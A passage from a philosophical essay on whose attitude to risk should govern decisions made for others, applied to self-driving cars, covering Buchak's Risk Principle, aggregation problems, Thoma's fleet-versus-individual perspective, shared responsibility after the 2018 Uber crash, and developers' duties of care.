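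Defenders of deference usually argue that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are in her interest, or that respecting her autonomy means choosing as she would. Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, applies the deferential view to therapeutic uses of AI, where the patient gets the benefit as well as the risk. Thoma thinks the duty to defer may be stronger for a proxy, who makes a choice the patient would normally make herself, than for an official who sets rules that affect her. The skidding car fits neither description well, because pedestrians don't normally decide how cars steer, but most of us think a person has a special say over what happens to her own body.

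As with the client whose adviser gambled her savings, the case for deference is weaker if the patient's caution is only a strategy for getting what she values. Thoma compares such a strategy to a shopper's habit of always picking the left one of two identical lettuces. Someone shopping for her wouldn't wrong her by picking the one on the right. Risk attitudes may matter more than this habit, perhaps because they are part of a person's character, but Thoma points out that a cautious person might still be happy for someone acting on her behalf to take more risk.

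The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks a decision-maker is allowed to be more cautious than the patient, because the decision-maker would have to answer for a disaster. Thoma notes that if this reason lets decision-makers act on their own risk attitude, it is unclear why it should permit only extra caution. In practice, many people don't defer to the other person's preferences. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis found that what people predict others would choose is only weakly related to what they choose for them. Ballyk's two-person experiment in *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk* (2025) found that just over a third of decision-makers would accommodate the recipient's risk preferences, and that they favoured preferences close to their own. Owners who set a car's behaviour towards pedestrians may do the same.

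### The Risk Principle

Buchak combines the deferential and required views in her Risk Principle. Under this principle, someone making a decision for another person should use that person's risk attitude if they know it. If they don't, they should assume that the person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

Buchak's first example is an acquaintance whose painful shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure the pain of a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice unless you know that he would risk the heat. Heat would be fine, though, if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for a friend whose tastes you don't know. Learning that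 most people prefer chocolate would be reason enough to buy chocolate, but learning that most people would risk the heat is not reason enough to give it to your acquaintance if a sizeable minority would refuse.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the seatbelts in the back of her car don't work. She needs everyone's permission to drive them without working belts, but she doesn't need their permission to arrive late because she was having the belts repaired, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to ride without them. Buchak concludes that caution is the default and that people need a special reason to depart from it.

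An obvious objection is that lost benefits count too. If the man with shoulder pain turns out to have had a spasm, he has spent the afternoon in pain that heat would have cured. Why may he complain about a reckless choice but not a timid one? Buchak answers that the worse things turn out, the stronger the justification a choice needs. "It might have been a pulled muscle" is a decent reply to a man in moderate pain, while "it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible to a man in agony. This describes the asymmetry well but hardly explains it, and in her paper on climate change she admits that she doesn't know why it exists. She relies on its fit with our considered practices.

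Buchak has also suggested treating a person's possible futures like separate people and giving priority to the worst off. Thoma replies that this would justify caution even when we know the person is willing to take risks, so it doesn't support the part of the principle that says to defer to a person's known risk attitude.

The seatbelt case may be persuasive partly because of the stakes. Being late for work is a small loss, so even someone who maximised expected utility might well repair the belts. If one passenger would miss a final exam, the driver probably ought to ring him before going to the garage. The example shows that we need permission to expose people to serious injury for a minor convenience, but it is weaker evidence that we should attribute extreme caution to everyone whose attitude we don't know.

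Caution is especially doubtful when all the options are bad. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes choose a riskier option for someone even if it has a lower expected value. Suppose braking will certainly leave a pedestrian so badly disabled that she loses 70 units of wellbeing. Steering gives her a 75% chance of losing 100 and a 25% chance of escaping unhurt, for an expected loss of 75. Both a risk-neutral calculation and a cautious one favour braking. But if a loss of 70 would put a minimally decent life out of her reach, steering is her only chance of keeping one, and Hecht's argument suggests that taking this chance for her could be permissible. By contrast, Thoma cites Julian Jonker's view that we have especially strong reasons for caution when choosing for vulnerable people, such as those affected by development policy,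 if we don't know their attitudes to risk.

### Endangering someone for another person's benefit

In Buchak's examples, the person at risk also stands to gain. The man using heat on his shoulder gets relief if it works, and the carpool passengers get to work on time. But the cyclist gains nothing from the twenty seconds the car's owner saves. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) describes the Risk Principle as a rule for imposing risks on others. Buchak words it more narrowly, as a rule for making decisions *for* an individual.

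The difference affects her reason for deferring to bold people. If the heat goes wrong, you can tell a man who likes to take chances that the risk was worth it to him. You can't truthfully tell the cyclist this, because the pass had negative value for her on any attitude that gave the danger some weight. So the cyclist's boldness in other matters doesn't permit the car to pass. Applied literally to her, the principle would forbid the pass whether or not we knew her attitude, and it would also forbid a much safer pass.

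A more modest approach would use the cyclist's attitude to measure the burden on her and weigh that burden against the owner's gain. The project on moral rights at Stockholm University takes a step in this direction by letting attitudes to risk affect the strength of rights. If the owner gains 10, the car would pass a risk-neutral cyclist, whose burden is 8, and wait behind a cautious one, whose burden is 15.2. It would also wait behind a cyclist whose attitude is unknown, because it would treat her as cautious by default.

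Deferring to a bystander's own attitude to risk protects cautious people but leaves bold ones less protected. A woman who races mountain bikes at weekends would get less room on her way to work than other cyclists, for a stranger's convenience. She takes risks on the mountain because she enjoys them or wants to win, which doesn't entitle anyone else to put her in more danger. It would be fairer if a bystander's known caution increased her protection but her known boldness didn't reduce it. But then everyone would have a reason to claim to be cautious, and the burden would fall on other road users.

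Buchak's recent work doesn't remove the difficulty. In the abstract of a July talk, Buchak (2026) considers choices guided mainly by other people's interests, such as which charity to support or which policy to vote for. She argues that taking a risk for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several, and she uses this connection to build a general scheme for principles about risk. The scheme covers both known and unknown risk attitudes, and it allows several versions, one of which she prefers. The skidding car could fall under the scheme if it acts for the pedestrian's sake, but overtaking the cyclist to save the owner time is not guided by the cyclist's interests at all.

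### Two pedestrians and a coin

When an action endangers several people, respecting each person's attitude can conflict with reducing the total harm. Suppose a car has to choose between two manoeuvres that affect the same two pedestrians. Under the first, one pedestrian loses 10 and the other loses nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one harmed. Under the second, each loses 6 for certain.

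Both pedestrians weight the chance of a better outcome by the square of its probability. The flip gives each of them a half chance of losing 10 and a half chance of losing nothing, so each values it at −10 + 0.25 × 10 = −7.5 and would rather lose 6. Yet their total loss is 12 if the car does what they both want, and 10 if it takes the flip, however it lands.

Someone deciding for the pair can do the sums in either order.

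| Order of aggregation | Coin flip | Certain loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons first: add up the losses in each outcome, then apply the risk attitude | −10 | −12 | Flip |
| Outcomes first: value each person's prospect by their risk attitude, then add up | −15 | −12 | Certain loss |

With a fixed group and agreed probabilities, the order makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility. The flip is then worth −5 to each pedestrian and −10 in total either way. For someone who doesn't maximise expected utility, the methods can give different results because each pedestrian faces a gamble, while the pair is certain to lose exactly 10, so attitudes to risk don't affect how the combined loss is valued.

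Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that anyone who wants to respect people's attitudes to risk should value each person's prospects before adding those values together. He shows this with a case in which the totals are equal. Afryea and Beom-seok hold shares in a lottery with a hundred tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
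| Gamble E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| Gamble F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

E and F pay out the same two prizes whichever ticket comes up, though sometimes to different people. Both people have the same cautious attitude to risk and get the same value from money. Afryea prefers F because it guarantees her a million, and Beom-seok prefers F because he would rather have a 10% chance of five million than an 11% chance of one million. Many people share these preferences.

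It seems disrespectful to give them E. But someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are has no reason to favour F, since the outcomes are equally good on every ticket. Mogensen concludes that deferring to people's risk attitudes is incompatible with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes determines what we should do. Such deference fits much better with the contractualist demand for a justification to each person.

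Richard Pettigrew tries to reconcile the two. He would combine the attitudes of everyone affected into a single group attitude, giving extra weight to cautious people, and then apply it to the total welfare in each outcome. In the coin-flip case this method always picks the flip, because a certain loss of 10 beats a certain loss of 12 on any attitude. Pettigrew replies that we have to justify our choice of risk attitude to the people affected, but need not separately justify the resulting act to them. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. If Afryea asks why she got E when everybody wanted F, it doesn't help to say that E did as well as F when her own attitude was applied to the total, because the same is true of any attitude.

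I think Mogensen is right about the lottery, but the coin flip is a harder case. The car's operator can tell the pedestrians that the flip did less harm in total. The pedestrians can answer that no one person suffers the total harm, and that each of them would have chosen the smaller certain loss.

### Nebel's objection and Weithman's reply

Buchak's theory of distribution seems to offer a solution. It starts from a *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose between social arrangements without knowing who they will turn out to be. Buchak assumes that each of them has an equal chance of being anyone and takes the cautious default attitude to risk. They will then give extra weight to the possibility of being among the worse off, so the theory gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off. If squaring is the default, the worse off of two people gets a weight of three quarters and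 the better off gets a quarter. An outcome in which one pedestrian loses 10 and the other nothing then scores −7.5, while a loss of 6 each scores −6. The certain loss now scores better under both orders of aggregation, which matches the pedestrians' own preference.

Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that this harmony doesn't always hold. In his examples, Cat and Dan have the same attitude to risk and face two equally likely states of the world. Higher numbers mean that a person is better off. The last three columns apply Buchak's weights in different ways.

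| Option | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Worth to Cat | Worth to Dan | Persons first | Outcomes first | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39 | 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32 | 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

If we aggregate across persons first, we rank C above D, although Cat and Dan both prefer D. If we aggregate across outcomes first, we rank E above D, although D gives a better distribution in either state. Nebel thinks Buchak's argument leads instead to the method in the last column, where a single chooser has an equal chance of being Cat or Dan in either state. That method ranks F above both C and E, although C gives a better distribution than F in both states and both people prefer E to F.

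Buchak wants to justify choices to each person, so a method that overrides what everybody wants is awkward for her. The outcomes-first method avoids this problem but, strangely, can give a car reason to avoid information. Suppose the car could check a sensor, with no drawback, to learn which state is actual. It would choose D whatever it learned. Since the method ranks E above D without checking, it recommends not checking. The operator in the wheelchair example had a similar reason to stay ignorant.

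Nebel also shows that the conflict doesn't depend on Buchak's particular weights. It arises for any theory that lets people depart from expected utility in the way Buchak does, provided that two outcomes count as equally good when they differ only in who gets what. A designer who defers to such attitudes must therefore sometimes either override a unanimous preference or reject an option that is at least as good whatever happens. Thoma reports a weaker test, proposed by Nissan-Rozen and Fiat, which rules out an option only if another is certain to bring both a higher total and a more equal distribution. The pedestrians' preferred manoeuvre passes this test because it has a lower total than the flip but shares the loss equally.

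In his reply to Buchak, Weithman sets aside the Risk Principle and attacks her assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. To work out their chances of ending up in each social class, they would have to know how many people each class would contain under every principle they were considering. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this for some of the principles. He also argues that people choosing the most basic principles of justice shouldn't have such information, even if it were available and wouldn't bias them.

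This is a serious problem for a theory of how a whole society should distribute income and opportunities. It matters less for a rule about steering or overtaking, since a town can estimate how many people walk, cycle and ride in cars. Weithman allows that Buchak's framework may suit some narrower questions of distribution. Nebel's objection applies to those questions too, and Weithman's argument does not resolve it.

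### Whether the most cautious person gets a veto

Cat and Dan have the same attitude to risk, but real bystanders often won't. Suppose the car on the ice is skidding towards a group of people. Braking will certainly do 10 units of harm to each of them, while steering has a 10% chance of hitting them all and doing 80 units of harm to each. One of them is cautious and the rest are risk neutral.

If everyone must agree before the car departs from the cautious option, the cautious pedestrian can stop it from steering, so it has to brake. The others can't prevent this, although they regard braking as the worse gamble with their own bodies. Buchak considers requiring unanimity as a way to extend the Risk Principle to groups but doesn't endorse it, because it may ignore the preferences of less cautious people altogether.

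Adding up the value of each person's prospects lets the cautious pedestrian influence the decision without giving her a veto. With two risk-neutral companions, steering scores −8 − 8 − 15.2 = −31.2 and braking scores −30, so the car brakes. With three companions, steering scores −39.2 and braking −40, so it steers. In a group of ten, letting her veto steering would raise the expected loss from 80 to 100 to satisfy one person. If the car steers, she could still complain that the others have gambled with her safety, and adding people to the group doesn't weaken that complaint.

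Another option is to use the average attitude. Thoma describes Tobey Scharding's argument that honouring everybody's attitude would be unworkable, and that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude would accept it. This is easier to apply, and it doesn't let one unusually timid person decide for everyone. But it can't be justified to the cautious in the way Buchak wants, since about half the population may be more cautious than the average. Buchak also notes that people tend to give extra weight to the best outcomes as well as the worst, so a distribution based on their attitudes would favour the very well off along with the very badly off.

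### What "within reason" allows

A default of maximum reasonable caution is clear only if the limit on reasonable caution is clear. Buchak imagines someone who values a successful career in music ten times as much as one in law, and values failure in either at zero. Choosing law would be too cautious if she had a 98% chance of succeeding in music, while choosing music would be too bold if that chance were 0.1%. Buchak also rules out maximin, because it gives no weight to the chance that things go well.

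She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is not unreasonable but is close to the limit, though she calls this number very speculative. It implies a risk function with r(0.5) = 1/6, which a curve of the form r(p) = p^k satisfies when k is about 2.6. On that curve, the 10% chance of losing 80 is worth about −19, compared with −8 for a risk-neutral person. For very small probabilities, the curve multiplies the expected loss by about 2.6. A pedestrian with this attitude would treat a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million as a loss of about 2.6, which is cautious but wouldn't require stopping all traffic.

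The number constrains the weight given to rare accidents much less than this suggests, because it fixes the curve at only one point. Another risk-avoidant curve with r(0.5) equal to one sixth stays at r(p) = p/3 until p reaches 0.99 and then climbs steeply to 1. It gives the worst 1% of cases a weight of 67%, compared with about 2.6% on the smoother curve, yet both curves treat the worse half as five times as important as the better half. Most single manoeuvres on the road carry a danger well below 1%, so a designer would need a separate judgement about how much extra weight a reasonable person may give to rare disasters.

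Which kinds of caution the default should include is also unclear. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts Buchak's cautious default and argues that it should include a dislike of unknown probabilities. For example, one coin has come up heads in half of a great many tosses, and another has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. Most people would bet on either at even odds if they had to, but many would pay more to bet on the first. If this preference is reasonable, the default would favour driving software with a long safety record over a new version with the same estimated accident rate but much less evidence. But every new version starts with little evidence, so taking the preference too far could keep safer software off the road.

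### When nobody can know

A car may detect a pedestrian only two seconds before it has to act, and it can't ask her about her attitude to risk. It might infer her attitude from her age, sex or clothing, but Buchak is unsure whether such inferences are legitimate. If facts about a group give us knowledge of a person's attitude, we may use them under the Risk Principle; otherwise, the cautious default applies. A further objection is that even if young men are bolder on average, a car that took more chances with all of them would endanger the cautious ones because of how other young men behave.

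People who don't yet exist are the extreme case. In a simplified example from Buchak's paper on climate change, a policy of unrestricted emissions has a 5% chance of causing drastic warming, with a loss of 10,000 for future people, and a 95% chance of leaving them with a benefit of 500. A policy of limiting emissions cuts the chance of drastic warming to 1% but removes the benefit. Either policy could turn out badly or well for future people, so their attitude to risk matters. The first policy has an expected value of −25 for them and the second −100, so risk-neutral people would choose unrestricted emissions. With r(p) = p², the values are about −524 and −199, so they would choose limits. Any power above about 1.2 reverses the choice.

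Buchak argues that we should treat future people as very cautious because we don't know how much risk they would accept. Present people may have different preferences, but future people are at least as numerous and have much more to lose, so their preferences should carry at least as much weight. Mogensen objects that many future people will exist only if events turn out a certain way. A person has no level of welfare in an outcome where she doesn't exist, so we can't calculate the value of her prospects across all the outcomes or apply her attitude to risk to them. This objection doesn't affect the pedestrian on the ice, who exists whatever the car does.

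Uncertainty about people's risk attitudes matters less for small risks that recur often. Buchak compares a coin flip for ten dollars or nothing with a certain four dollars. People may disagree about a single flip, but a long series of flips will almost certainly average close to five dollars each, and nearly everyone would take the series. Similarly, a pedestrian who crosses the same road every day might accept unpredictable waits for cars if the average wait is shorter, but later crossings can't offset a fatal accident.

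Buchak allows a smaller group to decide on a larger group's behalf how much risk is acceptable if the larger group has authorised it to, as voters authorise a council, or if the smaller group is representative, like a well-chosen sample in a poll. Residents could tell a fleet operator, through a council or a poll, how cautious they want its cars to be. But the cars will also encounter children and visitors, who had no vote, and an operator that knows nothing about their attitudes would have to fall back on the cautious default.

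## The designer's and regulator's view: one policy for many decisions

Whoever writes the software for a fleet decides how thousands of cars will treat risk. Ordinary drivers never face a choice like that, and Thoma argues that it makes a difference to how the cars should behave. The argument has six steps:

1. Artificial agents that can't bear moral responsibility themselves make decisions on behalf of some human being.
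2. That human may be someone who would otherwise have made the single decision, such as the car's owner, or someone who controls many such decisions, such as a designer or regulator.
3. The answer determines how to describe the decision. From the *individual perspective*, it concerns one car on one occasion. From the *fleet perspective*, it is a policy for thousands of similar occasions.
4. On a single occasion, a reasonable person may play safe, even if the safer option has a worse expected result.
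5. Over enough independent occasions, playing safe almost certainly gives a worse total, so a person who controls them all should be risk neutral.
6. We therefore can't say how a machine should treat risk until we know whom it stands in for.

Until recently, hardly anyone could take the fleet perspective. Thoma points out that laws can only partly control human drivers, and a driver in an emergency has no time to deliberate. A programmer does have time, and has to write down some rule.

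Perspective and responsibility are separate questions. A company could program its cars with its best guess at what their owners would choose, without giving the owners any control. It would be taking the individual perspective, but it might still bear most of the responsibility for crashes. The fleet perspective still applies when designers defer to owners, because letting every car copy its owner's passing distance is also a policy, and the designers can estimate how many cyclists it will injure.

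### Changing lanes a hundred thousand times

In the lane-changing case, Thoma thinks a driver may reasonably stay in her lane and accept a 0.3% chance of killing the person stumbling at the roadside, to avoid a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. This takes more caution than it seems to, because changing lanes is only a third as likely to kill anyone, so a driver who stays must treat two deaths together as more than three times as bad as one. Buchak's rule doesn't easily justify staying either. If the driver squares her probabilities, staying is worth about −0.0060 and changing about −0.0040, so she should change lanes. To justify staying, she would need a risk function that gives the worst 0.1% of cases more than half the weight of the worst 0.3%.

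Thoma's other example is more convincing. A rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but someone who squares her probabilities values it at 0.75 and chooses the certain rescue, which few of us would call unreasonable.

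Now suppose a designer must set one rule for many cases of the lane-changing choice, and the outcomes of those cases are independent.

| Number of cases | Expected deaths from staying | Expected deaths from changing | Chance that changing kills more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 20 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.01% |

Over 100,000 cases, changing lanes will save about a hundred lives, and the chance that it will cause more deaths overall is about one in ten thousand. Thoma concludes that a designer who kept the cars in lane would be unreasonably cautious.

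A cautious designer could reply that giving extra weight to unlikely disasters is what caution means. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, defends risk neutrality but admits that pointing out that a worse result is unlikely may beg the question against such a person. However, moderate caution stops making a difference in the rescue case once the designer plans for a few rescues together. Someone who squares her probabilities prefers the gamble when she plans for at least three independent rescues. Someone who raises them to the power of 2.6, about the limit Buchak suggests for reasonable caution, prefers it when she plans for at least five.

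More repetitions are needed when the options save nearly the same number of people on average. Thoma also considers a rescue with a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 on average. Over a hundred repetitions, always taking this gamble has a 46% chance of saving fewer people than always saving one person for certain. Someone who squares her probabilities would need about 1,600 repetitions to prefer always taking the gamble.

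Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, describes further exceptions. He challenges Thoma's (2019) argument, in *Risk aversion and the long run*, that Buchak's rule gives approximately the same recommendations as expected utility theory if people are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action. Wilkinson proves that this usually happens when the series of decisions is long enough. But the series must be longer for more cautious people, and a single decision with high enough stakes can outweigh any given number of small ones. A car makes small decisions all the time, but releasing its software to the whole fleet may be a large one.

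The individual perspective may also favour risk neutrality more often than Thoma's examples suggest. Thoma accepts that it could do so for choices a user faces very often, and an owner whose car passes three hundred cyclists a year faces such a choice. Zhao goes further and argues that each of us should judge a choice as part of a larger series, such as all the uncertain decisions that people face collectively. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that, given plausible empirical assumptions, risk neutrality in moral decisions also follows from evidential decision theory, which tells people to treat their own choices as evidence about the world.

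If either argument is right, the driver should change lanes too, and it matters less whom the car stands in for. But Zhao sets aside choices that break moral constraints, including constraints against actively endangering people, so Zhao's argument may not apply to a driver who steers danger away from one person and towards two others.

### When every car has the same flaw

Thoma assumes the cases are independent, but cars running the same software can all fail in the same way. In Zhao's extreme example, a coin toss wins you $200 or loses you $100. A hundred separate tosses will almost certainly make a profit. If a single toss decides all hundred bets, you either win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and anyone who would refuse a single $100 bet would refuse this one too.

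A less extreme version could affect the lane-changing policy. Suppose all the cars use the same software to judge the speed of traffic behind them, and the engineers aren't sure how well it works. They think there is a 90% chance that changing lanes causes a fatal crash in 0.05% of cases, and a 10% chance that the true figure is 0.55%. The average risk is still 0.1%, so nothing changes for somebody considering a single case. Over 100,000 cases, however, there is a 90% chance of about 100 deaths and a 10% chance of about 1,100.

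Changing lanes still leads to 200 expected deaths, compared with 300 for staying in lane, but it now has a one-in-ten chance of killing several hundred more people than staying would. Leaving aside small random variations, a designer who squares her probabilities values changing at −290 and staying at −300, so she only just prefers to change. If she raises them to any power above about 2.1, she prefers to stay, and at a power of 2.6 she values changing at −340. A designer can therefore keep the cars in lane without exceeding Buchak's limits on reasonable caution. Software also estimates the stumbling pedestrian's 0.3% risk, so a careful designer would check that figure for shared errors too.

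The engineers could reduce the danger by introducing the policy gradually. After 10,000 cases, they would expect about 5 fatal crashes if the software worked well and 55 if it didn't, so they could easily tell which was true. If it didn't work well and they went back to staying in lane, about 380 people would die instead of 1,100. Even at a power of 2.6, this plan is better than never changing lanes. But about 110 of those people would die during the trial, compared with 30 if the cars had stayed in lane. Those killed in the trial would be what the father in Chandler called a company's "real-world mistake". A trial also can't reveal a flaw that a later update introduces.

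A regulator could also encourage variety. If ten companies each handled a tenth of the cases with independently written software, and each program had the same 10% chance of the flaw, the expected number of deaths would again be 200. But all ten programs would have to be flawed to cause 1,100 deaths, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. In practice the companies might buy the same sensors or train on similar data, in which case their failures wouldn't be fully independent.

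### Who is in danger under each policy

Even if the cases are independent, the designer is nearly certain only of the total. In an early seminar talk, Thoma set aside how risk should be spread between people, calling it a separate problem that especially worries contractualists. That question is hard to set aside when an AI system endangers bystanders.

Staying in lane exposes 100,000 people at the roadside to a 0.3% chance of death each. Changing lanes exposes 200,000 people in other cars to a 0.1% chance each, and about 200 of them will die who would otherwise have lived. Someone in one of those cars might ask why the designer moved the danger to her. The designer could answer that fewer people die this way, but that gives her no reason to accept her own share of the risk. A better answer is that each person at the roadside would otherwise have faced three times her risk. An ex ante contractualist,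 who compares people's prospects one at a time, could accept that answer.

This approach also casts doubt on the cautious driver's reason for staying in lane. She wants to avoid two deaths at once, but dying together is no worse for either person in the other car than dying alone. If we value each person's prospects separately, as Mogensen's account of respect for risk attitudes requires, a special dislike of double deaths counts only if the two people in the car share it.

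Sometimes the policy that minimizes expected deaths puts one person at greater risk than anyone would face under the alternative. Suppose staying in lane has a 0.1% chance of killing three people at a bus stop, while changing lanes has a 0.2% chance of killing a motorcyclist. Over 100,000 independent cases, changing lanes reduces the expected deaths from 300 to 200. But the motorcyclist faces twice the risk that anyone at the bus stop would have faced, so the only justification for changing lanes is the lower total. Utilitarians would think that is enough, while an ex ante contractualist would side with the motorcyclist.

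The total is even less persuasive when the people in danger get nothing in return. In the invented example of the cyclist on the narrow road, the owner loses 10 by waiting, and passing has a 10% chance of causing the cyclist a loss of 80. Over 100,000 encounters, the owners lose 1,000,000 under a policy of always waiting, and the cyclists lose about 800,000 under a policy of always passing. Passing is virtually certain to do less harm in total, but about 10,000 cyclists get hurt so that other people can save time. Thoma's argument can give a designer a reason to be risk neutral about the total, but it doesn't show that an owner's time may outweigh a cyclist's injury.

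### What each answer costs

The individual perspective has a drawback that Thoma thinks its supporters haven't acknowledged. Designers would have to ignore consequences they control and choose software that will almost certainly kill more people than an available alternative, and regulators would have to not intervene.

Still, Thoma sees some reason to take the individual perspective besides the argument from liberal neutrality. An owner decides whether to use the car and often has to supervise it. She may see the crash and remember it for the rest of her life. She bears a considerable burden if she feels responsible for a choice that she didn't make and that nobody tried to fit to her judgement.

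The fleet perspective avoids the extra deaths, but the machines will sometimes act differently from how a thoughtful person would on the spot. It also gives governments or technology companies control over decisions that millions of people used to make for themselves. Users will have to live with the consequences of choices they would not have made, and may stop feeling responsible for the machines they use. Thoma doesn't say which perspective should prevail, and allows that the answer may vary by context.

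The case for the individual perspective seems weakest in traffic. A cautious doctor who makes sure of saving one patient may be following a considered judgement about a hard case, but a driver's passing distance is usually a habit, and the people it endangers have no reason to care whether it suits her. Concentrated control is a more serious worry, because a company that sets passing distances for a whole country could set them badly everywhere. The answer is to check the company's decisions, because handing them back to individual owners would not protect cyclists any better.

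### Shared responsibility

Many writers say that designers and users share responsibility for what a machine does. Thoma thinks this is harder to defend if what is best from the designer's perspective differs from what is best from the user's. If cars stay in lane because their owners would, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the extra hundred deaths. It also seems unfair to blame an owner for a gamble she would have rejected, if her car took it because gambling is better overall. Anyone who must answer for a decision has some claim to have it judged from their own perspective, but these claims can't all be met when the perspectives conflict.

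Thoma grants that users often make the final decision to use a car, knowing how it will behave, but thinks they can still resist blame for programming that makes sense only as a policy for thousands of cars. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin would hold all users responsible together, because thousands of people may use the same car in the same way, and luck determines which few ever meet a stumbling pedestrian. Thoma notes that making the manufacturer responsible would also keep users' blame from depending on luck.

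The designer and user could also divide responsibility by task. The designer would answer for the policy, and the user for what she controls, such as keeping the sensors clean or supervising the car when she has agreed to. This would meet much of Thoma's objection, but it works only if each person can do their part.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a case where that condition wasn't met. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. The car's system first detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of the object. It alerted the test driver with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and the driver said she believed it was still working.

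Uber's system also delayed hard braking by one second, to avoid false alarms and give the driver time to take over. A longer delay would have reduced needless braking but increased the danger to anyone in the road. Neither the driver nor the pedestrian chose how to balance those risks. US crash investigators named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". She was the only party indicted, for negligent homicide, and accepted a plea deal for a lesser crime.

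Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that companies should tell users exactly what their role is and give them enough time to perform it. They also warn developers against asking users to approve a system's plans at the last second just to avoid liability. By the same reasoning, an owner who selects "assertive driving" hasn't taken responsibility for the car's passing distance if nobody told her what distance that setting uses.

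### Duties to other people, and cautious defaults

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have a duty of care, which requires precautions against foreseeable harm. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and someone who never has the brakes checked is negligent. A developer who releases a fleet without testing how it behaves under different attitudes to risk is like the second driver. In the example of the flawed speed estimates, the developer would be negligent if it could have found the flaw with ordinary testing but didn't. It would be reckless if it knew about the 10% chance and still released the software everywhere at once.

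These duties extend beyond the product's users. Developers have to set guardrails against reckless users and also watch for harm that no user intends. For example, a user who is extremely risk averse about being late might get a car that drives 30 mph over the limit, because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. Telling a system to be cautious therefore doesn't protect bystanders unless the designer specifies which losses it should be cautious about.

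Other harms appear only when many systems act alike. Traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, and cautious drivers have to keep up because going much slower would be dangerous. A large fleet of self-driving cars designed to take more risks could put the same pressure on other drivers. A designer who tests one car at a time would miss this effect.

For users whose attitude to risk is unknown, developers could adopt Buchak's cautious default. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this default assumes a strong kind of risk aversion, because it gives more weight to money an investor loses than to money she fails to make.

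This objection has less force for bystanders. When a car waits behind a cyclist, the cyclist doesn't miss out on anything, and the owner loses twenty seconds. But a cautious default doesn't clearly determine what the car should do in the lane-changing case, because both options endanger somebody. It could also lead to deaths if applied to the release of new software, because delaying a safer program while its makers look for flaws keeps less safe cars on the road.

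A developer can set different defaults for different decisions. The designs that Clatterbuck and colleagues list include systems whose attitude to risk varies with the stakes and the type of decision. A car could follow its owner's attitude to risk when choosing between a reliable route and one that is usually faster, but ignore it when deciding how closely to pass a cyclist.

### The developer's own attitude

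Any default carries risk for the developer, since a cautious system may annoy bold users and a bold one may hurt people and ruin the company. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that how a developer weighs these possibilities depends on its own attitude to risk. They find it very plausible that, because developers have so much at stake, proper alignment should respect developers' attitudes to risk as well as users'.

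A company has a legitimate interest in avoiding lawsuits and scandals, which will often make it careful, but its losses may differ greatly from the harm it does. Suppose the company with the uncertain speed estimates must pay £3 million for each death. Staying in lane costs it about £900 million. Changing lanes has a 90% chance of costing £300 million and a 10% chance of costing £3.3 billion. With a power of 2.6, the company values changing lanes at about −£1,020 million, so it keeps its cars in lane.

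Now suppose the developer would go bankrupt after paying £1 billion. The worst case then costs it £1 billion instead of £3.3 billion, so it values changing at about −£470 million and takes the gamble. Its attitude to risk is the same, but £2.3 billion of the possible loss now falls on the victims' families. A regulator who respected the developer's attitude would let this happen. Requiring the developer to insure against the full loss would remove the distortion, if any insurer would take on a risk that large.

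Even a company that gave full weight to every death would have no special authority to decide how much danger strangers should face. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that voters can remove a president who takes more risk than they are comfortable with, whereas AI systems may be subject to little democratic oversight. They expect a few companies and models to dominate at first, so a few people could make decisions that millions of people used to make.

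## A public standard: reasonable care and limits on risk to third parties

Courts had to decide whose attitude to risk should count long before software existed. In the 1830s, Menlove built a hayrick at the edge of his land, near two cottages owned by his neighbour, Vaughan. Damp hay can heat up until it catches fire, and Vaughan warned him of the danger. Menlove answered that "he would chance it", according to H2O's *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an entry in an open legal casebook. The rick caught fire and the cottages burned down.

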